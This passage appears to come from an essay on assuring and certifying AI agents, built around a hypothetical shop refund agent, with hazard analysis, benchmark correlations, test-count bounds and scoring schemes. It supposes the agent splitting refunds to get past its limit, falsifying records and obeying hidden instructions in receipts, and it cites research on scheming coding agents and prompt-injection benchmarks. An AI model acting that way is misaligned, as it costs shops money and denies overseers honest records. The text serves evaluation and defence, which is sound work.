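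A component and a whole system need different claims. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 images. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many images the car takes of the same person, how fast it is going and what else could trigger the brakes. Similarly, a low error rate for the refund agent's model can't establish that the shop's payments are safe.

Vehicle engineers also have to decide how much detail their scenarios need. Hawkins explains in *Defining operating scenarios* that nobody can list every situation on a public road, and advises making scenarios simple enough to cover but detailed enough to include anything important to the hazard analysis. For the refund agent, "a customer claims £300" is too simple because it leaves out whether the customer has already had a refund on that order. Listing every way a customer might word the claim would be endless.

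York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy has since published an overall argument called BIG, for "balanced, integrated and grounded", which brings technical and social questions into one safety case (Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*). Such a case for the refund agent would need to consider what the courier does with a report of a missing parcel, because a false report is much more harmful if the courier docks drivers' pay without checking.

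### Can analysts think of enough hazards?

The refund agent's analysis includes the driver only because someone thought of lost pay. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that hazard analysis is not an exact science and that even the best methods require skill, knowledge and experience. They also argue that nobody recognised any of the new hazards recent computer systems posed to society as a whole until the harm was done. One of their examples is web advertising, which led to widespread surveillance of what people do online.

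They are more optimistic about AI systems with a specific function, such as agents that make travel arrangements, because the function and the setting limit what can go wrong. Analysts can often anticipate these systems' hazards by asking how a careless or dishonest person would do the same job. This works well for the refund agent, since a clerk might well split a refund to avoid asking a manager for approval. Analysts can also extend older methods such as HAZOP, in which they ask what would happen if an output were late, wrong or absent. For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding "is a lie", "is biased" and "is offensive".

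Bloomfield and Rushby cite some evidence that hazard analysis finds hazards people have missed. Jatho and colleagues applied STPA to a system that monitors prescriptions and to a face recognition system used in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. Their results don't show how many hazards they failed to find, and Bloomfield and Rushby still call for new methods suited to AI. General-purpose models are much harder to analyse because the analyst would have to consider everything people might use them for.

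Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, suggest using causal models to support stronger statements about whether safety requirements are complete and consistent. A causal model for the refund agent might show that an outdated payment record leads the agent to underestimate what a customer has already received and then overpay. The analyst could then check whether the requirements block every path to a hazard, though the check covers only the causes in the model. Burton and colleagues accept that some uncertainty will always remain, and recommend revising the assurance repeatedly and being open about how strong each claim is.

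Bloomfield and Rushby's own approach, Assurance 2.0, requires people to look for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false. For software that adds up the payments on an order, one defeater would be that two payments arrive at the same moment and each passes the check before the other is recorded. The vendor would have to fix this or narrow the claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that sometimes the top-level claim itself needs to change. It also reports that the paths to harm were easier to list for a coding agent that schemes against its users than for a future superintelligence. A set of dimensions derived from hazards is therefore much more convincing for an agent with a narrow job.

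### Comparing products and paying for the analysis

If two vendors each derive their own dimensions, a shop may receive one attestation with seven results and another with nine, with few matches between them. Even two analysts studying the same agent could produce different sets, which would count against the criteria under the IAASB's test of reliability. A fixed list is better in this respect.

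More formal methods can reduce the variation between analysts. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, reports that a formal method for identifying causes made the analysis more rigorous and repeatable, and often found previously unknown flaws. The method also added steps and rules, and took longer to teach.

A shop choosing between two refund agents could also write its own list of losses and hazards and give it to both vendors. The results would then be comparable because the agents would have the same job in the same shop. This wouldn't help anyone compare a refund agent with a coding agent, but hardly anyone has to choose between those. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that other industries moved from codes of practice to assurance cases after learning that assurance has to address the hazards of a specific system in its own environment.

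Cost is a harder problem to solve. Bloomfield and Rushby report that assurance for the most critical aircraft software typically costs more than developing the system. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes cost as the main limit on the use of STPA, rather than doubts about the method's value. A small vendor might reasonably prefer a list that someone else has already paid to write.

A less dangerous system needs less analysis. Dstl relates the amount of assurance to the likelihood and consequences of failure, and to how many copies of a system are in use and for how long. For a vendor with one refund agent in one shop, a few days of work on the agent's four hazards would probably be enough. If 5,000 shops installed the same agent, the same fault could cost far more, but the vendor could spread the cost of a fuller analysis across all the shops.

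*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes a tool that uses a language model for repetitive parts of the analysis and helps engineers trace each requirement back to a hazard and a loss. But if the model leaves out a hazard, a tired engineer may not notice. To address this problem, *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to such a tool. It derives 21 principles for the analysis the tool writes and eight for the software around it, and ties each one to the point in the code that enforces it.

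### Using a fixed list and a derived set together

UL 4600 already combines the two approaches, since its prompts remind engineers of common problems while the safety case has to address the specific vehicle. A practitioner could do something similar with AIUC-1, ideally deriving the refund agent's hazards before looking at the list so that the list doesn't limit what people think of.

The practitioner would then go through AIUC-1's requirements and match each one to a derived behaviour, add it, or record why it doesn't apply. The society domain would lead them to add unfair refusals to the behaviours, and the security domain would lead them to report the results of hostile trials both together and under each hazard. For requirement A001, they would extend the control structure to include the vendor and what it does with customers' messages.

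A claim that a requirement doesn't apply also needs evidence. A refund agent has no reason to help anyone make a chemical weapon, but its language model may be able to. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point about a medical advice system, which has no need to get such instructions from its model and should be unable to. The practitioner should therefore test whether a customer can get such instructions from the refund agent before leaving the requirement out.

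The practitioner would also look for derived behaviours that match no requirement in AIUC-1. Paying part of a claim before passing it on would probably be one. The attestation could list it as an extra requirement under the safety domain, so that a shop could compare the agent with others by domain and still see the result for a failure that matters to its own business. AIUC could then decide whether enough other agents share the problem to justify adding the requirement in its next quarterly revision.

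## How many dimensions to use and how to combine their results

AIUC-1 has six domains, and analysing the refund agent's hazards produced seven behaviours. No number suits every agent. A practitioner can judge a set by checking whether every material hazard falls under one of its dimensions, whether any two dimensions can fail separately, whether testers can measure each one, and what the measurements cost.

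The right number of dimensions also depends on how the attestation combines its results. In a weighted score, a longer list makes each failure count for less. If failing one dimension means failing overall, a longer list makes it harder to pass.

### When to add, split, merge or drop a dimension

Each hazard needs to be covered by a dimension, but not always by one of its own. If a scheme doesn't cover false reports about delivery drivers, its author could add a requirement under reliability. But few readers would guess that a result for "reliability" covers drivers' pay, so a separate dimension for harm to third parties would be clearer.

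| Decision | When it makes sense | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Add | A material hazard fits no existing dimension, or fits only one whose name would mislead readers | Harm to drivers, in a set that covers payments, privacy and security |
| Split | Two behaviours can fail separately, and a reader would respond differently to each failure | "Handles claims correctly" covers both paying false claims, which costs the shop money, and refusing valid ones, which costs customers money |
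| Merge | One cause produces both failures, and a reader would respond to them in the same way | Limits on refunds and limits on store credit, if the same software enforces both |
| Drop | No result would change a reader's decision | The agent's politeness, for a shop that cares only about payments |

If a hazard is serious but testers can't yet measure the behaviour behind it, the attestation should name the behaviour and give no conclusion on it. Readers will then know that the gap exists.

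A test that produces a number doesn't necessarily measure anything useful. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model to label stored records of agents' work as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

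2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69

Doing the same thing every time scored higher than five of the 21 models with usable results, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Before accepting a measure for a dimension, a practitioner should therefore work out what an agent would score that way.

### What correlations show about merging

If two tests always rank agents in the same order, an attestation might need only one of them. Researchers check this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

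In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, then set aside eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems.

Knowledge benchmarks correlated with reasoning benchmarks about as strongly as with one another, so separate results for the two would add little for someone choosing between models. But safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed, with many correlations close to zero or negative for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content. Two vendors could therefore both report a good result for "bias" after running tests that have little in common.

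A concept such as bias may have several parts that vary separately, so Desai and colleagues don't treat these weak correlations as proof of bad benchmarks. The remedy in an attestation is to state a narrower requirement. "The agent refuses valid claims at the same rate whatever the customer's name" leaves much less room for choosing a favourable test than "the agent is unbiased".

Some results tend to get worse as others improve. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Averaging the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless requests answered would give 50% both to a model that refuses everything and to one that refuses nothing. The same would happen if an attestation averaged the refund agent's success at rejecting false claims with its success at paying valid ones.

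Two dimensions can also correlate because of how they are scored. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge gave more similar results than benchmarks that shared a concept. BBQ is meant to measure social bias, but its accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did. Before merging two dimensions because their results agree, a practitioner should measure each in more than one way.

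All these benchmarks used single questions and answers, so they are weak evidence about agents that use tools. Wang and colleagues ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Eighteen models completed three of the benchmarks: R-Judge, InjecAgent (which tests agents with instructions hidden in the information their tools return) and AgentHarm (which tests agents with requests to carry out harmful tasks). The median correlation between scores from different benchmarks was only 0.22. They also cite a 12-model study that found low agreement.

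A shop's choice of model could therefore depend on which benchmark it read. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models. But hidden instructions succeeded against it in 68% of InjecAgent's valid cases, and it called 96% of R-Judge's safe records unsafe. AgentHarm treats a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it lacks the skill to complete the task.

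Correlations from a few models are also unreliable. Across seven models, AgentHarm scores and the ability to recognise safe records in R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Someone designing a scheme from only seven agents could easily merge or separate two dimensions because of a chance result.

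The best candidates for merging were AgentHarm and a jailbreak test, which uses prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Their correlation across 19 models was 0.72 after adjustment for general knowledge. Some agreement is unsurprising, because both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. But when Wang and colleagues accounted for several models coming from the same developers, the plausible range for the correlation was 0.17 to 0.97.

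General capability is a poor substitute for any of these safety results. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and safety. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), human ratings in three safety-related categories, including harmfulness and dishonesty under adversarial questioning, correlated negatively with most capability benchmarks.

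Pooled results can make capability look like a better predictor of resistance to attacks than it is. In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which compares ten models in ten languages, higher scores on a knowledge test went with fewer successful attacks, with a correlation of −0.47. Adjusting for each model's and each language's average reduced the correlation to −0.03, so most of it came from differences between models and between languages.

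Even a strong correlation across many agents doesn't show that a particular agent will pass or fail two tests together. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents break payment limits, 100 leak data, and the correlation between the two failures is 0.7. Then 73 agents do both, and an attestation based only on payment tests would miss the other 27 agents that leak data.

A strong correlation can still save money in early screening. A shop with 20 candidate products could run the cheaper of two tests on all of them, then run both on the one it wants to install. To merge the dimensions in an attestation, the practitioner would also need a reason the failures must occur together, such as a single piece of software that prevents both.

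### How the number of dimensions affects the test budget

The limits calculated for BlackLine's certification follow the general rule that, after n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Splitting 3,000 tests equally among more dimensions therefore raises the bound on each, from 0.6% with six dimensions to 1.2% with twelve.

A reader who relies on the whole attestation needs all the bounds to be right at once. Each has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so with six the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 30%. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% by the number of bounds. For k dimensions that share N tests equally, the corrected bound on each is about

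k × ln(20k) / N

| Claims | Tests for each | Bound on each, taken alone | Bound on each, if all must hold together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled claim | 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Six dimensions | 500 | 0.6% | 0.95% |
| Twelve dimensions | 250 | 1.2% | 2.2% |

Keeping the bound at 0.1% for each of twelve dimensions would take 36,000 tests, or about 66,000 with the correction. If each test cost 50p to run and check, the 66,000 tests would cost about £33,000, compared with £1,500 for the pooled claim.

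The division weakens the bounds less when one trial can test several dimensions. Suppose a customer claims £300 and attaches a receipt with hidden instructions. The practitioner can check whether the agent exceeded its £200 limit, obeyed the instructions and reported the outcome truthfully. If all 3,000 trials could reveal a failure on each of six dimensions, the corrected bound on each would be only 0.16%. But a trial counts towards a dimension only if the agent had a real opportunity to fail on it, so a £20 claim provides no evidence about whether the agent respects the £200 limit.

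The practitioner can also divide the tests unequally. For the refund agent's seven behaviours, they might use 1,500 tests for payment limits and 250 for each of the other six. Before any correction, the bound would be 0.2% for payment limits and 1.2% for each of the others. That would suit a shop that could lose much more from excess payments than from a slow reply.

The number of tests in a report can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If 3,000 tests consist of 100 situations in 30 wordings each, and the agent treats every wording alike, there are only 100 independent tests and the bound is 3%. Some tests may also produce no usable result. In Wang and colleagues' InjecAgent runs, the share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% depending on the model. At 38.7%, 500 tests would yield about 194 usable results, and the bound would rise from 0.6% to about 1.5%.

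### Why hostile tests don't give a failure rate for real use

These bounds apply to real use only if the tests are a random sample of the requests the agent will receive. Hostile tests aren't, because testers choose attacks they expect to work and often design the next one after seeing how the agent handled the last.

An agent's failure rate in use depends on how common each kind of request is. If a share wᵢ of requests are of kind i, and the agent fails on those at rate pᵢ, its overall failure rate is

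w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Suppose the refund agent breaks a rule in 0.01% of ordinary claims and 20% of claims with hidden instructions. If half the test claims contain hidden instructions, it will break a rule in about 10% of the tests. If only one in 1,000 of the shop's real claims contains them, it will break a rule in about 0.03% of real claims.

Testing can also underestimate how often the agent will fail. If fraudsters discover a wording that always works and share it online, 5% of claims might soon contain it. The agent would then fail on at least 5% of them, even if it had resisted all 500 older attacks in testing.

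To get a rate that applies to the shop, the practitioner could run a random sample of recent claims in a copy of its system. The bound would then hold as long as customers and conditions stayed much the same. The practitioner should report hostile tests separately, stating how many attacks the testers ran, how they chose them and how many succeeded.

Hsu and colleagues ask for similar disclosures in an Agent Reliability Profile. Each result has to come with a description of how closely the test setting matched the real one, including its data, tools, permissions and response times. A coverage record lists which conditions and actions testers tried and which they didn't.

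### Four ways to combine the results

Suppose the refund agent scores 9 out of 10 on every dimension except authorised scope, where it scores 2 because it regularly splits refunds. Authorised scope has a weight of 18%. The weighted total is

100 × (0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2) = 77.4

A shop that saw only "77 out of 100" would probably think the agent was fairly good at everything. The table shows what the shop would learn from this score and from three alternatives.

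| Method | Result for this agent | What the shop learns |
|---|---|---|
| Separate conclusions | Favourable on every dimension except authorised scope | Which behaviour failed, though the shop must decide how much that matters |
| Weighted score | 77 out of 100 | How the agent compares with others under the same weights |
| Floor rule | Fails, or gets a lower overall grade | That at least one result was poor |
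| Qualified conclusion | The agent met the criteria except that it split refunds to exceed its limit | What went wrong, and that the practitioner considered it material but not pervasive |

A weighted score lets good results on some dimensions make up for bad results on others. This is reasonable for qualities a buyer would trade against each other, such as speed and tone, but not for failures such as unauthorised refunds, because a polite reply doesn't recover the money.

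Adding dimensions makes the problem worse. With six equally weighted dimensions, an agent that scores 2 on one and 9 on the rest totals 78. With twelve, an agent with the same single low score totals 84. A vendor could therefore improve its agent's total by persuading the scheme's author to add dimensions on which the agent already does well.

A floor rule prevents this, because a poor result on any one dimension limits the overall result. But an assessor's mistake on one dimension can also decide the outcome, and adding dimensions creates more chances for a mistake. If an assessor has an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing a sound agent on each dimension, the agent's chance of at least one wrongful failure is 11% with six dimensions and 22% with twelve.

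A qualified conclusion requires more judgement than either rule, but it also gives the reader a reason for the result. If the refund agent splits payments but its other results stand, an "except for" conclusion fits well. If it also falsifies the records that the practitioner used to check privacy and truthfulness, the fault may be pervasive. The practitioner would then have to consider an adverse conclusion, or a disclaimer if no other evidence was available.

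### Weights and floors in Agent Certified

Future Proof Intelligence's *European AI Agent Certification Standard* (2026) sets out the Agent Certified scheme, which uses both a weighted score and minimum scores. The scheme's uptake is unknown, so it serves here only as a published example of how such rules work.

| Dimension | Weight | What assessors score |
|---|---|---|
| Trust & Safety | 18% | Prevention and containment of harmful or unauthorised actions |
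| Governance | 16% | Ownership, policies and oversight |
| Context Integrity | 14% | Quality of the information the agent uses |
| Product Maturity | 14% | Reliability and control of changes |
| Autonomy Envelope | 14% | Limits on what the agent does without human approval |
| Distribution Control | 12% | Who can use the agent and how much it can affect |
| AI Integration | 12% | Links to the organisation's records, approvals and escalation |

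The highest tier, Elite, requires a total of at least 75 and a minimum of 8 on every dimension. Advanced requires a total of 55 and a minimum of 6, and Certified requires a total of 35 and a minimum of 4. An agent that scores 2 for Trust & Safety and 9 for everything else has a total of 77, which is high enough for Elite. Because it misses the Elite minimum, the rule moves it down one tier, to Advanced. But 2 is also below the minimums for Advanced and Certified, so the one-tier penalty conflicts with the scheme's own requirements.

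One of the scheme's worked examples contains a similar error. A customer service chatbot scores 63 in total and is rated Advanced, even though it scores only 5 for Context Integrity. Under the floor rule, it should have been rated Certified.

Future Proof Intelligence expects two assessors with the same evidence to differ by no more than one point on any dimension. Within that tolerance, if one assessor were a point stricter on all seven dimensions, the total would fall by 10 points, which is half the width of the Advanced tier. A one-point difference on a single dimension could also put an agent above or below a floor. A reader should therefore look at the seven scores and the evidence for them before relying on the tier.

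The scheme uses the same weights for every sector and type of agent. A shop whose agent can pay refunds might reasonably care much more about unauthorised actions than a company whose agent only summarises documents, but both would have to give those actions a weight of 18%.

### The floor rule in *Toward Third-Party Assurance*

Kim and colleagues apply a stricter floor rule to five stages of an AI system's life, from choosing the problem to monitoring the system in use. The stages contain 41 subcategories. Assessors rate the process and the outcomes in each subcategory as Lagging, Basic, Intermediate or Industry-Leading, then use those ratings to grade the stage.

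| Finding within a stage | Grade for the stage |
|---|---|
| Assessors lack the access to rate a subcategory | 1 |
| They can rate everything, but something is Lagging | 2 |
| Nothing is Lagging, but something is Basic | 3 |
| Everything is Intermediate or better | 4 |

The lowest stage grade becomes the grade for the whole system. A vendor can't make up for poor testing with excellent data collection, and it can't improve its grade by withholding evidence of a failure. The report also gives each stage's grade, so a reader can see which stages are weak.

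The rule is blunt because any subcategory can lower the grade as much as any other. "Process documentation" appears in all five stages, so a system whose developers kept no accessible records of one stage could get the same 2 as a system with no way to respond when it causes harm. Occasional mistakes also matter more with 41 subcategories. If assessors had an independent 2% chance of wrongly rating each one Lagging, a sound system would have a 56% chance of receiving a 2.

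Kim and colleagues ran their two trials in organisations with more than 1,000 employees each. For the document-tagging tool, they interviewed four employees and learned that managers had pushed the project to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. For the housing tool, they interviewed seven people. One of the tool's users wanted to know how the model affected people downstream but had no way to find out.

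These findings show that the interviews can uncover real problems, including some that a test of the finished system would miss. They provide much less evidence about the floor rule. Kim and colleagues did not collect information on outcomes, such as the data used or the models' recorded performance, so the trials could not test the rule with a full set of ratings. The first trial was also a weak test of the rating scale, because they had used it to help design the scale. The tagging tool was already out of service.

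The six experts heard a short presentation of the method but did not apply it. Two thought assessors were unlikely to make errors, while three worried about differences in assessors' skills, judgement or information. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance. Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory.

### Combining the refund agent's results

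Hsu and colleagues keep the measurements separate and don't calculate a total score. Testers set minimum results, or floors, before they begin. If an agent fails a safety floor, the institution can't issue a Profile, however good the agent's average performance is.

They also apply a minimum to the strength of the evidence. A Profile has a level of assurance for its autonomy tier (T), operating domain (O), actions (A) and controls (C), and its overall level is

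min{L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C}

If an independent assessor tested the refund agent's actions but the vendor only described its controls, the overall level would be 1, the lowest. The shop could still see the separate levels. This lets a vendor pay for independent tests where the risk is greatest without making the rest of the evidence look stronger than it is.

For the refund agent, the practitioner could keep the seven behaviours and give a separate conclusion on each. Before testing, they would set a floor for each behaviour based on the harm a failure could cause. Slightly late refunds might be tolerable at a rate that would be unacceptable for leaks of customers' addresses. If the agent fell below a floor, the practitioner would describe the failure in a qualified or adverse conclusion and not offset it against better results on other behaviours.

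A shop comparing several agents could still use a weighted score, but only for agents that met the minimum on every dimension. The shop should choose the weights itself, because one shop may lose more customers through slow refunds while another loses more money through false claims.
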